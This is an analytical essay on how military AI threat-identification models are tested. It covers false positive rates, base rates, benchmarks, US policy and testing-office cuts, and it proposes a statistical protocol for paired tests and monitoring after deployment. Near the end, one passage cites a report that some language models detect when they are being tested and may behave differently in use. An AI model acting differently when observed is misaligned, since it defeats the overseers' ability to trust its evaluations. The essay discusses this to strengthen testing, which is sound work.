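Park and colleagues report accuracy and graded scores, but no false positive rates, calibration or results at realistic base rates. None of the eight question types requires the model to decide whether a particular vehicle, message or person is hostile, so no answer could be a false positive in that sense. If the training had made the model more likely to call an ambiguous vehicle hostile, these scores would not show it. The small test of SAMChat did count how many civilian images the model wrongly flagged.

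The researchers could measure calibration with their existing questions, because the model assigns a probability to each of the four options. If it were nearly certain of every answer, its 86% accuracy would give an expected calibration error of about 0.14. They have reason to check because of the preference training, which raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, within the margin of error, and took most of its examples from an open training project called Tulu. Xiao and colleagues found that a model from that project, Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, was badly overconfident.

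Park and colleagues released SALUTE for research, not for military operations. Armed forces may have better tests that they do not publish. The US Army keeps the questions in its MilBench benchmark secret so that they don't end up in training data. Only eligible government and allied staff can get the full JointStaffBench, which tests knowledge of the US Joint Staff's work. These restrictions also prevent outsiders from checking whether anyone is measuring false positives.

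### ARMOR 2025 and the law of war

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general models know the rules that US forces must follow. The Virginia Tech researchers used three language models to write 519 three-option questions from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation, and people checked the answers against the original texts.

One question describes an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what legal limits apply. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers must take feasible precautions. The question gives the number of civilians, whereas a threat identifier would have to work out who is a civilian. The planners of the Minab strike needed to know that the building was a school, and did not need a model to learn that the law protects schools.

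Scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. The researchers mention 21 models but list results for 20, many of them small or already outdated. With 519 questions, the margin of error near the top is about two percentage points, so the test can hardly rank the best models. The strongest models did well in one of the twelve categories, "Positive Identification and Hostile Intent", but its questions test knowledge of the rules for identifying a threat and include no sensor data to interpret.

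Johns and colleagues also counted refusals, which they treat as failures because every question has a lawful answer. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or 9 of the 519 questions. Models cannot choose an option for too little information to decide, so they earn no credit for recognizing uncertainty, which a threat identifier should often do. The study does not report calibration or false positive rates. The researchers say that the benchmark leaves out uncertainty in sensor data, and that a high score does not show a model is ready for autonomous use.

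### Sorting people into targets and bystanders

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) comes closer to threat identification, though its purpose was to assess how useful AI models would be to people who misuse them. In one part of the study, general models read simulated social media posts from two fictional protest movements and sorted people into targets of interest, their close associates, and people irrelevant to the investigation. There were 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty.

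Claude Mythos Preview did best and Claude Sonnet did worst. The Chinese open model Kimi K3 and two other Claude models fell in between. Anthropic warns that the posts contained repetitive, artificial phrasing and that the results are a better guide to differences between models than to performance on real data.

A false positive here would be a bystander the model classified as a target. Anthropic scored the models by F1, which does not separate false positives from misses. Suppose there are 100 real targets. A model with a precision of 90% and a hit rate of 60% finds 60 of them and wrongly flags about 7 other people. A model with a precision of 60% and a hit rate of 90% finds 90 and wrongly flags 60. Both have an F1 of 0.72, although the second wrongly flags about nine times as many people.

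F1 also depends on the base rate. If the second model got its score on a group of 1,000 people, it wrongly flagged 60 of 900 bystanders, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In a population of 100,000 that also had 100 targets, that rate would produce about 6,660 false positives. Precision would fall to about 1.3%, and F1 would fall from 0.72 to 0.03. Anthropic does not give separate false positive rates or measure calibration, so readers cannot make this adjustment for the models it tested.

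Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that general models often marked civilians and ambulances as targets in synthetic drone scenes. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, so the study gives no false positive rate.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. A later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March 2026.

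According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon's directive requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" operational tests. The systems must also be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A realistic test of a threat identifier would have to include harmless objects in roughly their true proportion, but a tester could easily call a test realistic because of its terrain and weather alone.

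With some exceptions, senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Breaking Defense notes that the deputy secretary can waive most of this review for urgent military need. In 2019, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

The directive covers weapon systems, so a language model that suggests targets to a person may fall outside it. Such models are already in use. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war. That work supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would extend the directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, which suggests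 that the current text does not clearly cover such AI.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests that show whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Its authorized civilian posts fell further, from 126 to 30, and it also lost its contractors, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

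The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. It also found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. As of February 2026, the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in a fast-track route for new weapons. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

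In a separate review of the Pentagon's general test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers help plan a purchase from the start and that testing continue in repeated rounds with input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The recommendations are not specific to AI, but repeated testing is especially important for a model that developers keep fine-tuning, because each round of training can move its threshold.

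### What Congress might require

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security finds that nearly all of them call for testing but give little detail on what a system should have to demonstrate. Senator Adam Schiff's proposal, the most detailed, would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, however the military buys the system.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its ban on autonomous lethal force if, among other conditions, the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how testers count errors. The next table uses invented figures.

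| | Human operators | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Errors in a test with equal numbers of threats and harmless objects | 12.5% | 10% |
| Threats missed among 10,000 objects, 10 of them hostile | 2 | 0.5 |
| False positives among the same 10,000 objects | about 500 | about 1,500 |

The AI system would pass the balanced test and then flag three times as many harmless objects in the field. Comparing false positive rates separately, at similar hit rates, would prevent this.

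The Senate's defence bill keeps Slotkin's ban but omits the waiver. It would also require tests in realistic operational conditions and a review of the risk to "nontargets". Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved these rules while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House bill is less prescriptive. The two chambers usually vote on a compromise in December or January.

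### The dispute over speed

Supporters of fast fielding argue that delay leaves troops without protection they could have had. Hegseth wrote in the memo that cut the test office, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The memo projected savings of $300 million a year. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

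The government has applied the same reasoning to AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy emphasizes using frontier models, the most capable general models, on the battlefield. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reports that President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster.

This argument has some merit. Enemy drones change quickly, and a model may be out of date by the time it passes a year-long test. Maven's developers also improved their models in 2022 by retraining them on images from a war that had already begun.

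Critics say the military is giving up its means of finding faults before they hurt someone. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials say that cuts to military testing could speed up fielding but remove independent oversight. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

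In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a professor of international law, argue that AI companies largely set their own safety standards. They also object that the tests for whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support. They want the military to test the whole system before deployment, including the data, the operators and the pace at which they work. They also want governments to prove beforehand that such a system can operate within the law, so that the public does not have to prove harm afterwards.

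Speed can take the place of accuracy as a measure of success. The Pentagon says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. The figure does not show whether the faster check found as many errors, and nobody has independently verified it. The Pentagon credits the assistant to its centre for civilian protection, which shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

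Whether to test a detector before using it depends partly on how soon users would discover a fault. Suppose a new detector would save ten lives a month, but has a 10% chance of a fault that would make it cause 40 deaths a month instead. A one-month test that reliably found the fault would lead to an expected nine deaths by delaying the detector's use, but would prevent an expected four deaths for each month that the fault would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Testing first therefore saves lives on average if users would take more than about two and a quarter months to discover the fault.

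False positives can stay hidden much longer than missed threats. Users often discover a missed threat at once, because a drone that gets through explodes, but a strike on a harmless driver whom the system flagged as a fighter may remain in the records as a success. The US military has said it cannot tell which of its strikes used AI, so it would struggle to trace such errors to a model. The Senate bill could help by creating a central record of failures in autonomous weapons and military AI, but Just Security notes that few of the senators' proposals specifically require anyone to report harm to civilians.

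## A test that would detect lost discrimination before deployment

A model's test score can improve while the model gets worse at telling threats from harmless cases. Suppose a developer tests a model before and after fine-tuning on a set in which 90% of the cases are threats. The general model finds 80% of the threats and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless cases. The fine-tuned model finds 95% and wrongly flags 35%. Accuracy rises from 81% to 92% because the set contains so few harmless cases.

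| | General model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 35% |
| Accuracy on the test set | 81% | 92% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.03 |
| Precision when 1 case in 1,000 is a threat | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| False positives among 10,000 such cases | about 1,000 | about 3,500 |

Accuracy rises by 11 percentage points because harmless cases make up only a tenth of the test set, so false positives hardly affect the score. The developer could have done slightly better without any training by lowering the general model's threshold. In the bell-curve model, a threshold low enough to find 95% of threats would have raised the false positive rate to only 32%.

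To detect lost discrimination, testers need to run the general and specialized models on the same cases and compare their hit rates at the same false positive rate. If the specialized model does not find more threats at that rate, the agency has no reason to prefer it on accuracy.

A classifier's precision can depend heavily on the base rate of the test. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the surface of the ocean. Experts check the images it flags. An earlier version of the software had a precision of 79% on a test in which half the images contained internal waves. Its precision at the same threshold was 19% in operation, where about one image in 20 contained them.

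### Freezing the models and the test cases

Before the test, testers should finalize both models, the prompts, the thresholds and the measures that will decide the result. The general model should also get a carefully written prompt and its own best threshold. In the SAMChat study, a more direct question more than doubled the number of military images that one model identified. If only the specialized model gets the better prompt, that kind of gain will look like an effect of fine-tuning.

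Developers should not see the test cases, because if they can keep adjusting a model and checking its score, they gradually fit the model to the test. Pinelo and colleagues sealed 30,740 images, chose the threshold for their new model on other images, and scored the sealed set once.

The US Department of Defense (2024) requires a similar precaution in its manual on operational tests of AI. Testers must keep an independent dataset that shares no cases with the training data and developers never see. But the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not yet cover fine-tuned language models.

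### Harmless cases that resemble threats

A test needs two sets of harmless cases. One is a random sample from the places where the agency will use the system, to estimate the false positive rate after deployment. The other contains cases that look like threats, such as round fields and remote industrial sites for a model that searches for missile bases.

The second collection is necessary because look-alikes can cause most of the false positives even when they are uncommon. Suppose they make up 2% of harmless objects, and the model wrongly flags 4% of them but only 0.01% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is:

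0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.01% = 0.09%

Look-alikes account for almost 90% of that rate. A random sample of 3,300 harmless objects would include only about 66 look-alikes, too few to show reliably whether fine-tuning had made the model worse at rejecting them. A separate set of 2,000 look-alikes would be large enough. Testers should not report the false positive rate on that set as the rate to expect in the field, because they chose its cases for their difficulty.

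In the satellite project, the classifier often mistook a banded texture, probably sea ice or wind patterns, for a group of internal waves. Of 40 harmless images that had repeatedly misled the classifier, one version flagged 36 on average and a redesigned version flagged 21. Training on a wider variety of harmless images also raised precision by 4.5 percentage points at a fixed hit rate. Bringing the ratio of wave images to harmless images closer to the real ratio did not help.

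### How many harmless cases a test needs

Suppose one case in 1,000 is a threat and the agency wants at least half of all alarms to be real. A system with a 90% hit rate then needs a false positive rate of no more than about 0.09%, as in the earlier example of 10,000 objects.

If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent harmless cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, this chance must be no more than 5% when f is exactly at the limit:

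n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0009) ≈ 3,300

The system therefore has to pass about 3,300 independent harmless cases without a false positive. If threats were ten times rarer, it would need about 33,000.

A test this small will also reject many good systems. A system whose true rate is half the limit would probably still make at least one mistake in 3,300 cases. Testers can allow some false positives and keep the same 95% confidence if they use more cases, as the next table shows.

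| False positives allowed | Harmless cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,300 | 22% | 74% |
| 2 | 7,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 11,700 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 18,800 | 77% | over 99% |

Measuring the hit rate takes fewer cases. About 385 threats are enough to estimate a hit rate of 90% to within 3 percentage points. Threats can be more common in this part of the test than in the field, because testers can calculate precision for any base rate from the hit rate and the false-positive rate. Matching the real proportion would require about 385,000 harmless cases for 385 threats.

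All these numbers assume independent cases. Ten photographs of one farm are not ten independent tests, because a model that mistakes the farm for a missile site once will probably do so again. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that a collection is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of images of each place and r is the correlation between results for the same place. With ten images per place and a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 18,000 images to match 3,300 independent cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives similar corrections for tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, notes that correct margins of error can be more than three times as wide as the usual ones. Cutting a margin of error to a third takes nine times as many cases.

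In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's official test of British police software, a face-search program produced no false positives in 3,914 searches at its stricter threshold. If the searches were independent, the true false positive rate would be below 0.08% with 95% confidence. But the photographs came from only 401 people. If every photograph of the same person gave the same result, the limit would be 0.75%. The real limit is between these figures.

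Repeated scenes can also make test images resemble training images. The satellites in Pinelo and colleagues' project pass over the same places every 12 days, which can produce nearly identical images. The researchers designed a strict split that kept whole locations out of training, but their main results come from a looser split that allowed images of the same location in both sets. This may be one reason the model did better on the sealed images than it did later in operation.

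### The low end of the ROC curve

A false positive rate of 0.09% lies at the far left of the ROC curve, and the area under the whole curve is a poor measure of performance there. Testers should plot both models' full curves with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, and report each model's hit rate at false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and the level the agency needs.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that fine-tuning can move accuracy and performance at low false-positive rates in opposite directions. They compared Llama-3-8B with a version fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table gives the percentage-point changes after fine-tuning.

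| | Accuracy | Hit rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | +2.9 | −15.7 |
| Without written reasoning | −3.1 | +8.2 |

In both rows, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion about performance at low false positive rates. With reasoning, the fine-tuned model found 77% of the unsafe text at its default threshold but flagged 15% of the safe text. When the researchers tightened the threshold to a 1% false positive rate, it found only 14% of the unsafe text, compared with 40% for the same model without reasoning. Reasoning had made the model nearly certain of many of its mistakes, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excluded a large share of its correct detections.

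Fine-tuning can also improve both measures, as it did with and without reasoning for models that checked whether an answer agreed with a source document. The curves with and without reasoning could still cross. For one of these models, reasoning generally increased the area under the curve but lowered the model's hit rate at false positive rates below 1%.

To draw the curve at low false positive rates, testers need scores with many possible values. Chegini and colleagues found that on several datasets, testers could catch no unsafe text at a 1% false positive rate by setting a threshold on the model's stated confidence, apparently because the model used only a few different percentages. Token probabilities worked better. If a service does not provide them, testers can count how often an answer recurs, but five repetitions give only six possible scores.

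Measuring low false positive rates also requires many harmless cases. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of software that screens genetic designs for hazards, had 362 harmless examples. It warns that a threshold for a 1% false positive rate is unstable because it depends on about four of them. A set of 362 is too small to measure a rate of 0.09%.

### Paired tests of the two models

When two models judge the same cases, only the cases that exactly one model gets right help show which is better. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses just those cases. Testers should apply it separately to threats and harmless cases.

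Suppose both models judge 5,000 independent harmless cases. The general model wrongly flags 40 of them (0.8%) and the specialized model 55 (1.1%).

| | Specialized model passes the case | Specialized model flags the case |
|---|---|---|
| General model passes the case | 4,938 | 22 |
| General model flags the case | 7 | 33 |

The models disagree on 29 cases. If they had the same false positive rate, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of 22 or more heads in 29 tosses is about 0.4%, so the increase is probably real. A test that treated the two rates as coming from separate samples would give about 6% and miss the increase at the usual 5% level.

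In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this method at Amazon to check whether compressing a language model had damaged it. They could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%. The original and compressed models were nearly identical, so their answers differed on few cases. Fine-tuning usually changes more answers, so testers would need more cases to detect an equally small difference.

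McNemar's test cannot distinguish worse discrimination from a lower threshold, since either can increase false positives. One solution is to set each model's threshold on cases outside the test set so that both have the same hit rate, and then compare their false positives on the test set. Another is DeLong's test, which compares the areas under the models' ROC curves. Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published it in 1988.

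For each threat, DeLong's test calculates the share of harmless cases that score lower. For each harmless case, it calculates the share of threats that score higher. The average of either set of shares is the area under the curve. Testers calculate these shares for both models, then subtract one model's share from the other's for each case. The variation in these differences gives the margin of error for the difference in area. The method assumes that cases are independent, but not that scores follow a bell curve. It can miss differences between curves that cross, so testers should also compare hit rates at the required false positive rate.

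In the opening example, the areas are about 0.933 and 0.924. Detecting such a small loss could take thousands of threats and thousands of harmless cases, so a test that finds no significant difference may be too small. Testers can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how much loss they would tolerate and requiring evidence that the actual loss is smaller. For example, an agency might tolerate a drop of 1 percentage point in the hit rate at the required false positive rate. The specialized model would then pass only if the whole margin of error for the drop were below 1 percentage point.

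Testers should also check the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no effect, and including changes that the test ought to detect. The first check is worthwhile because a model may answer the same question differently on different hardware, even with random sampling turned off. Kübler and colleagues cite differences of up to 9% in the accuracy of reasoning models after changes that should have had no effect. For the second, testers could use a copy of the general model deliberately trained on mislabelled lorries.

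### Subgroups, new sensors and stated base rates

Averages can hide large errors in confidence. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability of being hostile to every object it flags, and half the flagged objects are in desert and half in snow. If 95% of the desert ones and 65% of the snow ones are hostile, the model is calibrated overall but off by 15 percentage points in each place. Testers therefore need to measure calibration separately for each sensor, region and type of object. Measuring accuracy near 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 flagged cases per group, or 2,500 for ten groups. Testers also have to correct the probabilities for any artificial base rate in the test set.

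False positive rates can differ even more. At the lower of two thresholds in the British face-search test, the National Physical Laboratory found a rate of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Testers therefore cannot infer the risk to Black women from a satisfactory rate for Black men. When testers compare many groups, some differences will look significant by chance, so they should confirm any unexpected difference on new cases.

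The test should include sensors and regions that are missing from the fine-tuning data. Testers have to leave the threshold and any temperature scaling unchanged for these new conditions. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), a study of software that detects people in images, sets a threshold at a 5% false positive rate on familiar images and applies the same threshold to unfamiliar ones. If testers chose a new threshold for each sensor, they would measure what the system could do after someone had collected labelled data from that sensor, and an army may not have that data on the first day of a war.

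If operators will state the base rate in the prompt, testers should give both models the same cases with several stated rates, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Compared with the odds at 1 in 10, the odds for each case should be 11 times lower at 1 in 100 and 111 times lower at 1 in 1,000. An object rated at 50% when the stated rate is 1 in 10 should therefore fall to about 8% and 0.9%. The order of the cases and the ROC curve should stay the same. Laubrock measured overreactions in general assistants, so testers should not assume that a specialized model will adjust correctly.

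### Trials with human reviewers

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that good technical scores may not lead to good results in an operation. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists human-machine cooperation and "calibrated trust" among the areas to test. A trial should measure the final decisions reviewers make when working alone, when using the general model, and when using the specialized model.

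Each reviewer should see each case only once, because someone who remembers a case will do better for reasons unrelated to the model. Testers can divide the cases into three sets and rotate them, so that every reviewer works under all three conditions and different reviewers judge each case under different conditions. They then compare hit rates, false positive rates and time taken across the conditions.

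Testers should plant errors among the model's answers. The best ones are false positives from earlier tests, with the model's original explanation, since reviewers might easily recognize an invented mistake. Some should have the facts right but the conclusion wrong. Testers should also plant missed threats to find out whether reviewers still look for themselves when the model reports nothing. Testers can tell reviewers in advance that the trial contains errors, but not which answers are wrong or how many.

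A successful trial could allow the model a higher false positive rate. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of the real threats that the model flags and reject 90% of its false positives. Together, the model and reviewers would catch 85.5% of real threats. Half of the accepted alarms would be real even if the model's own false positive rate were 0.86%, almost ten times the earlier limit. Testers could use about 350 harmless cases instead of 3,300 to show that the model meets the new limit.

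The safety of the system would then depend on the reviewers' 90% rejection rate, which also needs evidence. If reviewers rejected 29 out of 29 independent planted errors, testers could be 95% confident that the true rejection rate was at least 90%. If reviewers missed one, testers would need 46 planted errors in total for the same confidence. One person's judgments are not independent of each other, so the trial needs many reviewers. It also needs some long sessions in which threats are as rare as in the field.

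The British evaluation did not include this step. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) cites visual checks by a trained operator and an investigating officer as a safeguard against false matches. The National Physical Laboratory excluded those checks from its test, so its results do not show how many false matches the operator and officer would catch.

### What a passed test leaves open

Wrong labels can overwhelm the measurement when the acceptable false positive rate is so low. Suppose one in 1,000 of the test cases labelled harmless is really a threat. A set of 3,300 such cases would contain about three threats, and a good model would probably flag them and fail. Experts should therefore re-examine every case that either model flags, without knowing which model flagged it. They should also check a random sample of the other cases, because they could otherwise find only the label errors that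 make the models look worse. Nobody can establish the truth about some military sites, so testers should report how the results would change if the labels for those sites were wrong.

No number of past cases can show how a system will perform against an enemy who studies it. The sample-size formula assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, but an enemy can disguise launchers or build decoys to cause false alarms. The Defense Department's manual calls for tests of evasion and of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. A separate team should try to deceive both models, and testers should report the team's success rate apart from the false positive rate on ordinary cases.

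Some language models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently in use, according to evidence cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary work, with the same format, file names and mix of cases. Testers can also run the model on live data without showing its answers to anyone who would act on them, and compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in the test.

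Laboratory conditions can unintentionally be too easy. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* compares two tests of a system that searches crowds for people on a watchlist. At the same threshold, the system found 89% of the people it was looking for in the National Physical Laboratory's test, but only 50.7% in an Essex Police field experiment with paid actors. False identifications were extremely rare in the field experiment, so a test that counted only false positives would not have revealed the lower detection rate.

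An organization can also change the threshold after the test. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs raised the threshold of the national face-search system in 2024, after learning that it produced more false matches for women, Black people and younger people. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

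Those percentages do not show whether the lost leads were useful. In the laboratory test, a strict threshold reduced the hit rate only from 99.9% to 91.9%, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false matches. But police often search with poor images from security cameras, so they may have lost more real matches under the stricter threshold than the laboratory test suggests. The authorities refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office reports a hit rate of over 99% at the police setting, which implies that the current threshold is lower than the strict one.

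Approval should therefore apply to one combination of model, prompt and threshold. Publishing the full ROC curve for each subgroup would let outsiders estimate the effect of changing the threshold. The curve must come from tests of the product being deployed. Critics of Essex Police pointed out that the force had justified its threshold with a figure from tests of another company's software.

### Monitoring after deployment

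Testing has to continue after deployment because a model's performance can fall. Pinelo and colleagues' new model had a precision of 93% on the sealed test but 79% during its first five weeks of operation, and its hit rate fell from 83% to 67%. About 4% of the harmless images that experts reviewed in operation were false positives, compared with 0.34% in the sealed test. That increase is probably exaggerated, because the experts mainly reviewed images the model had scored highly. The same selection may explain part of the fall in the area under the ROC curve, from 0.993 to 0.933.

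To avoid this bias, an agency has to give every case a known chance of review. It could check every flagged case and a random 1% of the others, and count each missed threat in the sample as 100. This sample would still provide little information when threats are rare. If a million cases included 1,000 threats and the system caught 90% of them, it would miss 100, and reviewers would have to examine an average of about 10,000 unflagged cases to find one. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would help. In the satellite project, almost all of the missed waves that experts found had scores between 0.01 and the threshold of 0.935.

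Another way to measure the hit rate is to plant cases with a known answer. Essex Police used actors, and an army could place mock launchers on its own territory. Without such checks, the number of misses is unknown even if almost every alarm is correct. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face-recognition cameras in 2024–25 were correct. That is a precision of 99.5%, but it does not show how many wanted people walked past undetected.

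The false positive rate needs frequent checks because it can change quickly. The satellite model's rate tripled at the same threshold, from 0.34% to 1.0%, in a separate test on images that experts had checked about ten days after the researchers froze their dataset, although the model ranked images almost as well as before. Suppose a threat identifier examines 10,000 harmless objects a day and is expected to wrongly flag nine of them. If the agency investigates whenever there are 20 or more false positives in a day, it will investigate needlessly about once every two and a half years, and it will notice a tripling on the first day about nine times in ten. This works only if someone can quickly establish which flags were wrong. Rao and colleagues identify late, expensive or missing correct answers as a major obstacle to monitoring.

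For each case it reviews, the agency should record the model version, prompt, threshold, sensor, location, score, the reviewer's decision and how long it took, and later add what the object turned out to be. If the agency attacks a target, someone who did not approve the attack should establish what was there. The records should also include complaints and reports from outside the agency, which may reveal errors that its own staff recorded as successes. Analysts can then calculate false positive rates and calibration for each region and sensor, and check whether reviewers are accepting more of the planted errors over time.

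An agency should repeat the paired test whenever it fine-tunes the model again, changes the sensor or changes the prompt, and should compare the new version with both the general model and the version already in use. If it compares each version only with the previous one, small losses could accumulate. Ten updates that each lower the hit rate by half a percentage point could all pass a test that allows a 1-point loss, but together they would lower it by 5 points. The Defense Department's manual calls for criteria for when to retest and a way to return to an earlier version. Before deployment, the agency should decide which results would make it switch back and who has the authority to do so during an operation.
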